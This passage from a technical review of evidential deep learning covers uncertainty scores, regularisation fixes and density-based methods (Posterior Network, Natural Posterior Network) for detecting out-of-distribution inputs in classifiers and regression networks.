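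The penalty works only for patterns that several training classes share. Suppose that, among the training digits, only the 7s have a sharp corner at the top right. The penalty would then not discourage the network from treating such a corner as evidence for "7", and an OOD image with the same corner could get a lot of evidence. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (Zhao, Ou and colleagues, 2019) explains more generally that the penalty encourages high uncertainty where the network is likely to make errors, such as near the boundaries between classes, but not necessarily for inputs far from both the training data and any boundary.

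Near a class boundary, the penalty can produce high vacuity where the evidence should conflict. For example, a classifier might distinguish only 0s from 6s, and a common hurried loop might mean 0 half the time and 6 the other half. The training data contain many such loops, so the network should assign plenty of evidence to both classes. The squared-error loss encourages this, because it falls as the evidence for both classes grows equally. But the penalty discourages evidence for whichever class is not the label. With the penalty at full weight, the combined loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence for each class, a vacuity of 0.89. A detector that uses vacuity would then treat these familiar but ambiguous loops as unfamiliar.

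### How dissonance differs from vacuity

The formula for dissonance starts from the balance between the beliefs in two classes j and k:

Bal(j, k) = 1 − |bⱼ − bₖ| / (bⱼ + bₖ)

The balance is 1 if the beliefs are equal and 0 if only one of the classes has any belief. For each class, the formula averages its balance with the other classes, giving more weight to those with more belief. It then multiplies this average by the belief in the class itself and adds up the results:

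Dissonance = Σₖ bₖ × [Σⱼ bⱼ Bal(j, k)] / [Σⱼ bⱼ]

The inner sums run over all classes j other than k. Dissonance is zero if there is no evidence or if one class has all of it. The table compares four sets of evidence. The last comes from an example by Zhao and colleagues, who write it as the parameters (20, 20, 50).

| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
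| (20, 20, 20) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| (60, 0, 0) | 0.97, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (19, 19, 49) | 0.22, 0.22, 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Vacuity distinguishes (0, 0, 0) from (20, 20, 20), although both give the same predicted probabilities. It cannot distinguish (20, 20, 20) from (60, 0, 0) because their total evidence is the same, but dissonance can.

Dissonance is a poor OOD score by itself. The beliefs add up to 1 minus the vacuity, and no balance is greater than 1, so dissonance cannot exceed 1 minus the vacuity. If the network correctly assigns no evidence to an unfamiliar input, the input's dissonance is zero, the same as for a clear image of a known class.

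It may still help with OOD inputs that resemble two training classes at once. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might output substantial evidence for both classes when shown a fox, giving low vacuity and high dissonance. But a blurred photograph of a cat could produce the same output, so a detector that flags high dissonance would reject both images.

### Training for high vacuity and high dissonance

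Zhao and colleagues replace the penalty on misleading evidence with two terms that reward different kinds of uncertainty, vacuity on outliers and dissonance near the boundaries. Their loss is the expected squared error, minus λ₁ times the average vacuity on a set of outliers, minus λ₂ times the average dissonance on a set of boundary inputs. They set both weights to 0.01, which worked best on artificial data.

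The artificial data were points on a plane. Three classes of 1,000 points each made up three clusters arranged in a triangle, and 200 outliers lay in two groups, one to the lower left and one to the lower right. After training with the outliers, the network assigned high vacuity to the whole area below the clusters, but not to the areas above or beside them, where vacuity should ideally also be high. The researchers conclude that the choice of outliers is critical.

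They also trained LeNet on five CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. They used ships and trucks as outliers during training, and dogs, frogs and horses as the OOD test set. To find boundary images, they identified each training image's ten nearest neighbours by raw pixel values. The 500 images whose neighbours had the most conflicting labels formed the boundary set.

The vacuity term clearly improved results over standard EDL and softmax. The dissonance term made little difference by itself, but the network with both terms did best. These results are entropy curves for OOD images only, so they have the same weakness as those from the 2018 experiments. The improvement from the vacuity term also depends on auxiliary outliers, so this approach differs from OOD-free training.

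### Training images with too little evidence to learn from

A penalty that removes evidence can also stop a network from learning. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, by Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), traces the problem to the function that turns logits into evidence. Training changes the network in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. ReLU is flat at negative logits, and the other usual functions flatten as the evidence approaches zero. This makes the gradient tiny or zero, so the network learns almost nothing from images for which it produces little evidence.

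With ten classes, softplus evidence and the marginal-likelihood loss, the gradient for the correct class's logit has a size of about 0.27 when all the logits are 0 and about 0.006 when they are all −5. A softmax classifier has a gradient of 0.9 in both cases. Pandey and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes at zero evidence for all three of Sensoy and colleagues' losses, whether the evidence function is ReLU, softplus or exponential. The exponential function leaves a larger gradient than the other two when the logits are negative.

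They demonstrated the problem with four MNIST digits. A LeNet with softmax soon learned all four. An evidential LeNet with ReLU learned two and gave the others almost no evidence, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 training steps. The evidential network had no penalty on misleading evidence. Adding one makes the problem worse, because it pushes more images towards zero evidence and provides no gradient to bring them back.

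Without the penalty, a network trained on CIFAR-100 gave low vacuity to nearly all test images, including those it got wrong. Vacuity also stayed low on images altered to cause mistakes. A stronger penalty raised vacuity on the altered images but lowered accuracy.

Their solution is to add the term −u × z to the loss when the correct class's logit z is negative, where u is the vacuity. If u is treated as a fixed weight, this adds a gradient of size u. In the example with all logits at −5, the vacuity is 0.99, so the gradient grows from about 0.006 to about 1. The term shrinks as the evidence grows and is zero once the logit is positive.

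With softplus evidence, the new term raised CIFAR-100 accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.1%. With a strong penalty, at a weight of 1, it raised accuracy from 34% to about 70%. The term did not make the predicted probabilities reliable. With it, the network was much less confident than it should have been, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 26 percentage points. Without it, the gap was only 1.6 points, but this was because the network gave the classes nearly equal probabilities for many images and got most of those images wrong.

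Pandey and colleagues tested OOD detection after adapting a large pretrained image model to CIFAR-100 with only one or five labelled images per class. They used images of house numbers as the OOD data. With five images per class and a penalty weight of 1, the new term raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. The improvement was smaller at a penalty weight of 100.

The OOD score was one minus the top probability, so the experiment does not test vacuity directly. Better classification probably explains part of the gain. At the same penalty weight, the new term raised accuracy with five images per class from 48–49% to 74–77%, depending on the evidence function. A network that has not learned many of the classes also gives low top probabilities to ID images, which makes them hard to tell from OOD images. House numbers are also plainly different from the objects in CIFAR-100, so the result is little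 evidence of how well the method detects near-OOD inputs.

### Limiting evidence for the correct class

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, address the lack of a limit on evidence for the correct class. They argue that a network can satisfy the standard loss by making its internal features and weights larger, and that it then assigns high evidence even to random noise.

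Their loss comes from variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute exactly. Before taking the input into account, they assume a uniform Dirichlet distribution over the unknown class probabilities. The network's own Dirichlet distribution then approximates the updated distribution. A standard inequality gives a lower limit on the log probability of the label. Training raises this limit, which is the expected log probability under the network's distribution minus the KL divergence of that distribution from the uniform one. If labels vary around the class probabilities with Gaussian noise, the first term becomes the expected squared error that Sensoy and colleagues use.

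The main change extends the KL divergence to every class, including the correct one. For parameters of (9, 1, 5), the divergence is 1.77 whichever class is correct. Raising the first parameter to 900 increases it to 9.77, whereas the original penalty stays at 1.24 if class 1 is correct. A weight β scales the KL divergence.

The new penalty works against fitting the labels, so the loss is lowest at a finite amount of evidence, even for an image that the network recognises perfectly. With ten classes, this minimum is at about 5 units of evidence for the correct class when β = 0.1 (a vacuity of 0.66) and about 0.35 units when β = 0.5 (a vacuity of 0.97). A detector can still work if OOD images get even less evidence, but the vacuity no longer has its literal meaning. Tang and colleagues report β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 but also describe choosing β from values no higher than 0.1, so it is unclear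 how strong the penalty was in their experiments.

They also change the last layer. In an ordinary layer, a logit grows with the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes from the image. The new layer uses only the vector's direction. It stores a learned prototype vector for each class and computes the evidence as softplus(γ(c − m)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the prototype. Since a cosine is at most 1, the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)), though this limit can change during training because γ and m are learned. An OOD image gets low evidence only if its feature vector points away from every prototype, which the layer does not guarantee.

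Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Their results include Chen and colleagues' version of EDL, which has an adjustable λ and no variance term.

| Method | ID accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 82.0% | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| Chen and colleagues' EDL | 90.1% | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.874 |
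| Ensemble of five | 91.1% | 0.873 | 0.841 | 0.843 |
| Neither change | 66.9% | 0.333 | 0.651 | 0.618 |
| All-class penalty only | 73.9% | 0.825 | 0.734 | 0.784 |
| Cosine layer only | 80.3% | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| Both changes | 92.3% | 0.936 | 0.879 | 0.876 |

The two changes together gave the highest AUROC on all three OOD datasets, but most of the advantage over Chen and colleagues' version was on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which resembles the training data more closely, the difference was only 0.002. The false-positive rate at 95% rose from 58% to 66% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 58% to 19% on house numbers.

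The all-class penalty alone does not explain the improvement. Without the cosine layer, it did worse than standard EDL on flowers and CIFAR-100, and it reduced accuracy. Accuracy also differs considerably between the methods, which makes the AUROCs harder to compare. The standard EDL network in this comparison is a weak baseline, with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Pandey and colleagues reached about 95% with the same architecture.

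The differences were larger on medical images. The ID data were microscope images of blood cells, and the OOD data were images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. Standard EDL had AUROCs of 0.31, 0.43 and 0.15, so it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. The new method reached 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77. Tang and colleagues suggest that medical images produce unusually large features, which an ordinary last layer turns into evidence. They support this with the features of a few example images, so the explanation is tentative.

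Other tests used changed conditions instead of new classes. With strong random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the method's AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.69 for standard EDL. In driving scenes, its average vacuity rose from 0.41 to 0.58 when the researchers added artificial rain or fog. Chen and colleagues' method averaged only 0.23 on the unaltered scenes, and the higher value of 0.41 is consistent with a penalty that lowers evidence everywhere. Because these tests involve covariate shift, they support the method for failure detection at most.

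Tang and colleagues also claim to justify adding exactly 1 to the evidence, as standard EDL does. They prove an upper limit on the error for new data, which is lowest when the added number is 1. But the proof considers only numbers of 1 or more, and the limit keeps falling as the number gets smaller. The proof therefore doesn't show that 1 is better than the values below 1 that Chen and colleagues chose.

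### Comparing evidence across altered copies

In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) leave training unchanged and look for conflict when the network is in use. Their method, conflict-aware EDL, makes several copies of each input, with small changes that should not affect the correct label. It runs each copy through a trained evidential network and compares the resulting Dirichlet parameters.

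One measure of conflict is the standard deviation of each class's parameter across copies, divided by its mean and averaged over classes. For example, if two copies both give (11, 1, 1), the measure is 0. If one gives (11, 1, 1) and the other (1, 11, 1), the first two classes each have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5, so the measure is (0.83 + 0.83 + 0)/3 = 0.56. Each copy alone has low vacuity and no dissonance, so neither score would reveal the conflict. A second measure, like dissonance, rises when two classes both have substantial evidence in the same copy. When there is conflict, the method reduces the total evidence, which raises the vacuity.

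The method mainly targets adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the network. In one example, Barker and colleagues altered a picture of clothing more and more strongly and showed it to a digit classifier. Standard EDL gave it increasing evidence until the system accepted it as a digit, while conflict-aware EDL kept the evidence low. Across several datasets, the method reduced acceptance of OOD inputs by up to about 55% and of adversarial inputs by up to about 90%, with little loss of ID accuracy. These maximum reductions depend on the threshold for accepting an input.

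The method can improve an existing network without OOD examples or retraining, but it needs a forward pass for every copy, which loses part of EDL's speed advantage over ensembles. It also depends on the copies producing different evidence. If the input is a letter I, the network may produce evidence for a 1 on every copy, and the method would then find no conflict.

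## Regression networks that output evidence

A regression network predicts a number, such as the distance to the object at each pixel of a photograph, instead of a class. An ordinary one outputs only its best estimate, so a detector has no score to use. A common extension outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training makes the correct value as likely as possible under a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. The variance describes how noisy the data are (aleatoric uncertainty) and is not meant to describe how much the network has learned about a particular kind of input.

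In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) add epistemic uncertainty much as EDL does for classifiers. Their network outputs a Normal-Inverse-Gamma (NIG) distribution over the possible values of μ and σ², rather than a distribution over class probabilities. The NIG distribution has four parameters. α and β describe the likely values of σ², and γ is the centre of the likely values of μ. ν sets how closely those values cluster around γ, because μ has a variance of σ²/ν for any given σ². The network outputs all four in one forward pass, and softplus functions keep ν and β above 0 and α above 1.

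The prediction and both kinds of uncertainty follow from these numbers:

- The prediction is γ.
- The aleatoric uncertainty is the average of σ², which is β/(α − 1).
- The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ, which is β/(ν(α − 1)).

Suppose the network outputs γ = 2, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2. The prediction is 2, the aleatoric uncertainty is 2/2 = 1, and the epistemic uncertainty is 2/(4 × 2) = 0.25. The average of four measurements, each with a variance of 1, would also have a variance of 0.25, so Amini and colleagues interpret ν as a number of "virtual observations" behind the prediction. If ν were 400, the epistemic uncertainty would fall to 0.0025 and the aleatoric uncertainty would still be 1.

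A detector can use the epistemic uncertainty as its OOD score. Unlike vacuity, which never exceeds 1, this score has no upper bound. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), which applies these methods to Earth system science, points out that "I don't know" has no explicit definition when the target can be any number.

### Fitting the four outputs

The training data contain one correct value y for each input. To compare it with the NIG distribution, Amini and colleagues average the Gaussian density at y over all the values of μ and σ² that the NIG distribution allows. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom. The tails become lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. The loss is the negative log of this density at y:

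½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log[Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)]

where Ω = 2β(1 + ν). In the example, the loss is 0.87 if the correct value is 2 and 1.04 if it is 2.5.

This loss alone makes the network overconfident, so Amini and colleagues add a penalty. They could not reuse the one for classifiers, which measures the KL divergence from a distribution with zero evidence. The NIG version of that distribution would have ν = 0 and α = 0, and the KL divergence from it is undefined because the formula contains Γ(0) in one direction and divides by zero in the other. They tried replacing zero with a small amount of evidence, ε, but the results were so sensitive to ε that no penalty weight had the desired effect.

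The classification penalty also requires separate evidence for each wrong answer, because it applies to the evidence for every class except the labelled one. In regression, every number except y is wrong, and the network does not output separate evidence for each of them.

The new penalty is the size of the error multiplied by the total evidence, which Amini and colleagues define as 2ν + α:

|y − γ|(2ν + α)

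If the correct value in the example is 2, the error and the penalty are both zero. If it is 2.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (8 + 3) = 5.5. The network can lower the penalty by predicting more accurately or by reducing its evidence. The penalty is multiplied by a weight λ and added to the training loss.

The right penalty weight, λ, depends on the task, partly because the penalty depends on the target's units. Converting depths from metres to millimetres multiplies every error, and therefore every penalty, by 1,000, but only adds a constant to the Student-t loss. Amini and colleagues call choosing λ one of the method's main limitations. In their test on a simple curve, uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero as they reduced λ and became excessive when λ was large. Choosing λ based on uncertainty outside that range would mean tuning on OOD data.

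### Tests on a curve and on driving scenes

Amini and colleagues trained a small network on noisy samples of y = x³ with x between −4 and 4, then tested it between −6 and 6. With the penalty, the epistemic uncertainty was low inside the training range and grew outside it, as desired. However, the test has only one input variable, and the OOD inputs lie directly beside the training data.

A larger test used depth estimation, with more than 27,000 training photographs of indoor scenes and a measured depth for each pixel. The evidential network was about as accurate as an ensemble of five networks, with a fifth of the parameters and less than a third of the running time. Its uncertainty also matched its errors more closely on ID images, with a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

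The OOD images came from ApolloScape, a dataset of outdoor driving scenes. For each image, the researchers averaged the entropy of the predicted distribution, which increases with the predicted variance. Entropy was clearly higher on the driving scenes than on new indoor scenes. They plot the AUROCs and describe the evidential network as on par with dropout and ensembles. Streets look very different from rooms, so this is a far-OOD test. It does not show whether the network would also be uncertain about less obvious changes, such as an unusual kind of room.

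Amini and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that their method captures higher uncertainty on OOD data without OOD examples in training. In their reply to reviewers, they agreed that the method gives "no guarantees" of high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They expected OOD examples to improve it, but considered needing them a serious limitation.

### Two outputs that the data cannot separate

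A Student-t distribution has three parameters, but the network outputs four numbers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the data therefore cannot determine all four. If γ and α stay the same, the loss depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. This expression equals 2.5 in the example, as it does for many other pairs of ν and β. The table keeps γ = 2 and α = 3 and assumes that 2.5 is the correct value.

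| ν | β | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Student-t loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.51 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, although most of the uncertainty is aleatoric in the top row and nearly all of it is epistemic in the bottom row. Their losses differ only in the penalty, which is always lower for a smaller ν. If training minimised the total loss completely, ν would approach zero wherever the data contain noise.

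More data would not solve this. Noise causes errors however many examples there are, so the penalty would keep pushing ν down. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly warns that, for evidential methods in general, the "epistemic" part of the uncertainty may not vanish even with infinite data.

Meinert and colleagues repeated the curve experiment with 50 networks, using noise with a standard deviation of 3. The width of the Student-t distribution came out close to 3, but the aleatoric uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, peaked at only about 0.7. The networks had learned the total uncertainty roughly correctly but divided it wrongly between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

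Even so, epistemic uncertainty rose outside the training range, as Amini and colleagues had found. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to differences in how quickly the network learns parts of the curve. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the error, so ν falls fastest where the early predictions are worst, and the push weakens as they improve. The errors in the first few epochs therefore largely determine how small ν becomes, and the epistemic uncertainty mainly reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Its value has no standard statistical meaning, though comparisons between inputs can still be useful. At x = 6, there are no training errors to push ν up or down, so ν there depends on how the network extrapolates.

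Meinert and colleagues propose using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. The width is 0.91 in every row of the table, so the data can determine it. But 1/√ν ranges from 0.5 in the top row to 10 in the bottom row, so the new epistemic measure, like the old one, cannot be determined from the data. They acknowledge that they cannot fundamentally fix the method.

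They also changed the penalty, because the original reduces evidence wherever the data are noisy, even if the network has learned those data well. Their version divides the error by the predicted width. They tested this idea on a flat line with a narrow spike in the middle and noise variance 100 times larger to the right of the spike than to the left. The network could not fit the spike, so epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and similar on both sides. It was lopsided with the original penalty, but roughly symmetric with a modified loss that used a Gaussian instead of the Student-t distribution and divided the squared error by the predicted variance. On the cubic curve, however, results with this modified loss varied more between training runs.

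Their repeat of the depth experiment matters most for OOD detection. The original epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which they regard as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The new measure, 1/√ν, was less useful. They then trained an ordinary network that outputs only a mean and a variance. With longer training, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but separated indoor scenes from driving scenes better, probably because it becomes much too large where the network fits poorly. The success on ApolloScape therefore only weakly supports the idea that the evidential network had learned how much evidence it had.

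Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic and advise users to validate its output carefully. They consider it valuable for systems that hand uncertain inputs to a person, because such systems need a useful ranking more than an exact value. They also suspect that no method based only on a loss can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. General theorems about such methods address this question.

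### Training examples that lose their influence

Evidential classifiers learn almost nothing from images for which they produce little evidence, and regression networks have a similar problem. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the softplus function that keeps α above 1. If the raw output before softplus is −5, α is 1.007 and the aleatoric uncertainty is about 149 times β. The slope of softplus there is only 0.007, so training barely changes α, even if the uncertainty is far too high.

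They add the term −|y − γ| log(exp(α − 1) − 1) to the loss. The logarithm reverses softplus and recovers the raw output, so the term equals minus the error times the raw output. It pushes that output up at a rate equal to the error, however low the output is.

This repair opposes the original penalty, which pushes α down when there is an error. If the new term has at least as much weight as the penalty, together they always push α up, so errors increase this kind of evidence. The penalty can then reduce evidence only through ν.

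Ye and colleagues tested the repair on the cubic curve and on depth estimation. In some tests they deliberately started training with α close to 1. The original method remained far too uncertain there, but the repaired network recovered. The table gives the calibration errors for depth estimation.

| Method | Start with α near 1 | Normal start |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t loss only | 0.225 | 0.198 |
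| With the original penalty | 0.226 | 0.137 |
| With the penalty and the new term | 0.024 | 0.029 |

The improvement from a normal start is large only compared with Ye and colleagues' own run of the original method. Amini and colleagues had reported an error of 0.033 for that method with the same task, penalty weight and number of training steps, close to the repaired network's 0.029. Ye and colleagues also used ApolloScape as OOD data and found that the new term separated it better from indoor scenes. This is again a far-OOD test, and they show the result only in charts of entropy.

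In *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, Wu, Shi and colleagues found that evidential networks often predict less accurately than ordinary regression networks. Their explanation is that the network can lower ν on a difficult example instead of improving its prediction. As ν approaches zero, the loss becomes almost insensitive to γ, and the prediction stops improving. They call this evidence contraction.

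A small ν slows learning only when it also widens the predicted Student-t distribution. In the earlier example with a correct value of 2.5, the slope of the loss with respect to γ has a magnitude of 0.67. If ν falls from 4 to 0.04 and β stays at 2, the distribution's width grows from 0.91 to 4.2, so an error of 0.5 becomes small relative to the width and the slope shrinks to 0.03. If β fell along with ν so that the width stayed at 0.91, as in the table of equivalent outputs, the slope would still be 0.67.

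Wu and colleagues add the squared error, divided by the total predicted variance, to the loss. They treat the variance as fixed when they compute the gradient, so this term trains only the prediction, γ. Dividing by the variance makes the term's gradient shrink in the same situation as the original gradient, although they argue that the term always gives γ a gradient. In the example, lowering ν from 4 to 0.04 reduces the term's gradient from 0.8 to 0.04. The term gives accuracy more weight in training but doesn't remove the cause of the problem.

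With the added term, the typical error on nine standard regression datasets was lower than or equal to that of the original method. For example, it fell from 3.06 to 2.67 on Boston house prices and from 4.23 to 3.02 on power plant output. The quality of the predicted distributions changed less consistently and was slightly worse on two of the datasets. Wu and colleagues did not test OOD detection, so their results do not show whether the term makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

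### Ways to settle the division

The fixes by Ye et al. and Wu et al. keep all four outputs and leave the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty undetermined. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle physics study, compares the original penalty with the constraint 2α = rν, where r is a constant. This constraint removes one output, leaving three free numbers that match the three parameters of the Student-t distribution.

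The constraint makes the division unique, but the result depends on r. For the Student-t distribution in the earlier example, r = 1 gives ν = 6 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.18, while r = 2 gives ν = 3 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.31. The constraint also links ν to the degrees of freedom, which describe how heavy the error tails are. Occasional large measurement errors would produce heavy tails and therefore a small ν, even for familiar inputs.

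*PEEL* (2026) instead gets additional information from simulations of computed tomography (CT), where software reconstructs an image from X-ray measurements. Repeating a simulated scan with different noise shows how much of the variation in the reconstruction comes from noise alone. The method first trains the main network with the Student-t loss, then freezes that network's features and trains a separate output to predict the noise variance from the simulations. Simple algebra then gives β and ν. In the earlier example, the data determine that α = 3 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2.5. If the simulations give an aleatoric uncertainty of 1, then β must be 2 and ν must be 4.

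This approach needs a reliable simulator or repeated measurements of the same thing, which a collection of single photographs does not provide. The noise estimate is also a network output, so it could be wrong on an OOD scan, and the error would carry over into ν.

Other recent work still uses the original outputs. *Trust It or Not* (2026) applies the Student-t loss and the original penalty to each coordinate of points in a three-dimensional reconstruction. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), which trains a network to stand in for simulations, combines the original penalty with Wu and colleagues' term. It also uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust the predicted ranges so that they contain the correct value as often as intended. The adjustment is reliable only for new inputs from the same distribution as the held-out data.

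*ELECTRIC* (2026), another CT method, treats the four outputs as working quantities to be judged by their calibration, how well they track errors and the quality of the final images. It also describes a stricter alternative, in which ν would be a starting value plus the number of actual observations, but leaves this for future work.

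## Taking evidence from the density of the training data

An evidential network trained only on in-distribution data can still assign a lot of evidence to unfamiliar inputs. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) adds that the total evidence over all possible inputs has no limit, so it can be much larger than the number of training examples. Their model, PostNet, estimates how common an input's features are in the training data and calculates the evidence from that estimate. It trains without OOD examples, unlike the Prior Networks it was designed to replace.

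### From density to pseudo-counts

PostNet computes its Dirichlet parameters in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network without its output layer, turns the input into a short list of numbers z, called the feature vector. It has six numbers by default, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.
2. For each class k, a density model estimates p(z | k), which is high where the feature vectors of that class lie close together.
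3. Multiplying this density by the number of training examples in the class, Nₖ, gives a pseudo-count, which serves as the evidence: eₖ = Nₖ × p(z | k).
4. The Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = eₖ + 1, as in EDL.

Suppose there are three classes with 1,000 training examples each. If the density at z is 0.02 for class 1 and practically zero for the others, class 1 gets 20 pseudo-counts. The parameters are (21, 1, 1), and the vacuity is 3/23 = 0.13. The table adds two other inputs.

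| Densities at z | Pseudo-counts | Vacuity | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0, 0) | (20, 0, 0) | 0.13 | Familiar, class 1 |
| (0.015, 0.015, 0) | (15, 15, 0) | 0.09 | Familiar, but class 1 or 2 |
| (0.00001, 0, 0) | (0.01, 0, 0) | 1.00 | Unfamiliar |

An input in the middle row could be a hastily written digit that may be a 0 or a 6. EDL's penalty on misleading evidence tends to remove the evidence for such inputs, whereas PostNet can keep it because both classes have training examples nearby.

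The density model is a normalising flow, which reshapes a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, through a series of invertible transformations. Where a transformation stretches the space, the density falls in proportion. For example, stretching a line to twice its length halves the density along it. This keeps the total probability at one and lets the flow calculate the density at any point exactly. PostNet has a separate flow for each class, with only about 80 parameters.

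Because each density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts for a class integrate to Nₖ over the feature space. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. Raising the density around the training examples lowers it elsewhere, so training on in-distribution data alone can make the network give little evidence in the rest of the feature space. But the budget applies to feature vectors, not to inputs, so all images with the same feature vector get the same evidence, however many there are.

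### How PostNet trains and what it detects

The loss for a training example with correct class c is

ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) − λH

The first two terms are the expected cross-entropy from EDL, and H is the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Raising H is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, so the entropy term is the same all-class penalty that Tang and colleagues later used. Its weight λ is only 0.00001, so with three classes and all the evidence on the correct one, the loss would be lowest at about 100,000 units of evidence. The certainty budget therefore limits the evidence far more than the entropy term does.

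The researchers tested which parts matter by removing or replacing them one at a time. They used Sensorless Drive, a dataset of 49 measurements of the electric current in a motor, and held out two of its 11 classes as OOD inputs. The full model had an AUPR of 0.89, with ID as the positive class. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it to 0.83, training the flows on a frozen, pretrained encoder lowered it to 0.72, and removing the flows lowered it to 0.31. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.51.

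The results on images were less impressive. The next table shows the AUPR for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD data. The last column uses total evidence for PostNet and the variance between predictions for the other two methods.

| Method | ID accuracy | Top probability | Evidence or variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 72% | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble of ten | 81% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
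| PostNet | 76% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

PostNet's score is by far the best in the last column, but the ensemble's top probability scores higher. Within PostNet, evidence does no better than the top probability, as Chen and colleagues found for vacuity in standard EDL. If the OOD data were the standard test set of 26,032 house numbers, a random detector would have an AUPR of about 0.32, and all three methods would be well above chance using the top probability. A 2024 comparison of evidential methods also found no clear gain from density-based evidence.

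PostNet's clearest advantage is on extreme inputs. In one test, the networks received images of house numbers with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of the usual 0 to 1. PostNet detected them perfectly, while the ensemble scored 0.90 using its variance and only 0.63 using its top probability. But a simple check on the range of pixel values would also catch every such image.

### One density for classes, numbers and counts

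A flow for each class works only for classification. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, use a single flow for all the training data, which also allows other kinds of target. Their network, NatPN, sends the feature vector to two places. A linear layer turns it into a prediction m, and the flow estimates its density p(z). The evidence is E = B × p(z), where B is the certainty budget. NatPN then averages the prediction with a default m₀, which has a fixed weight w₀:

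(w₀m₀ + Em) / (w₀ + E)

For K classes, the default is equal probabilities with a weight of K, so the Dirichlet parameters are again evidence plus one. For counts, such as the number of bicycles people rent in an hour, the default is 1 with a weight of 1. If the linear layer predicts 50 rentals and the evidence is 49, the result is (1 + 49 × 50)/50 = 49.02. The result drops to 25.5 if the evidence is 1, and to 1 if there is no evidence. The default is not a sensible forecast of bicycle rentals, so a system should still reject predictions with low evidence.

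For regression, NatPN sets both ν and 2α of the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution to the total evidence, including the default weight. This is the constraint 2α = rν with r = 1. It fixes the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which the data do not determine in Amini and colleagues' method. It also makes ν depend on how common the features are, so ν can stay high for inputs that are noisy but familiar.

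NatPN's best results are in depth estimation. The researchers trained it on the dataset of indoor scenes that Amini and colleagues used and tested it on three kinds of OOD image. The table gives the AUPR for each method's epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Classrooms | Churches | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Amini and colleagues' method | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
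| NatPN | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

NatPN's typical depth error was 29.7 cm, slightly worse than the 28.9 cm of Amini and colleagues' method. The classroom result is especially useful because classrooms are more similar than streets to the rooms in the training data, which makes them harder to detect as out-of-distribution.

On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD data, NatPN's evidence had an AUPR of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the entropy of its predicted probabilities. An ordinary ensemble reached 0.83 with its variance and 0.85 with its entropy. With photographs of faces as OOD data, NatPN's evidence reached 0.77, higher than the 0.74 for the ensemble's variance.

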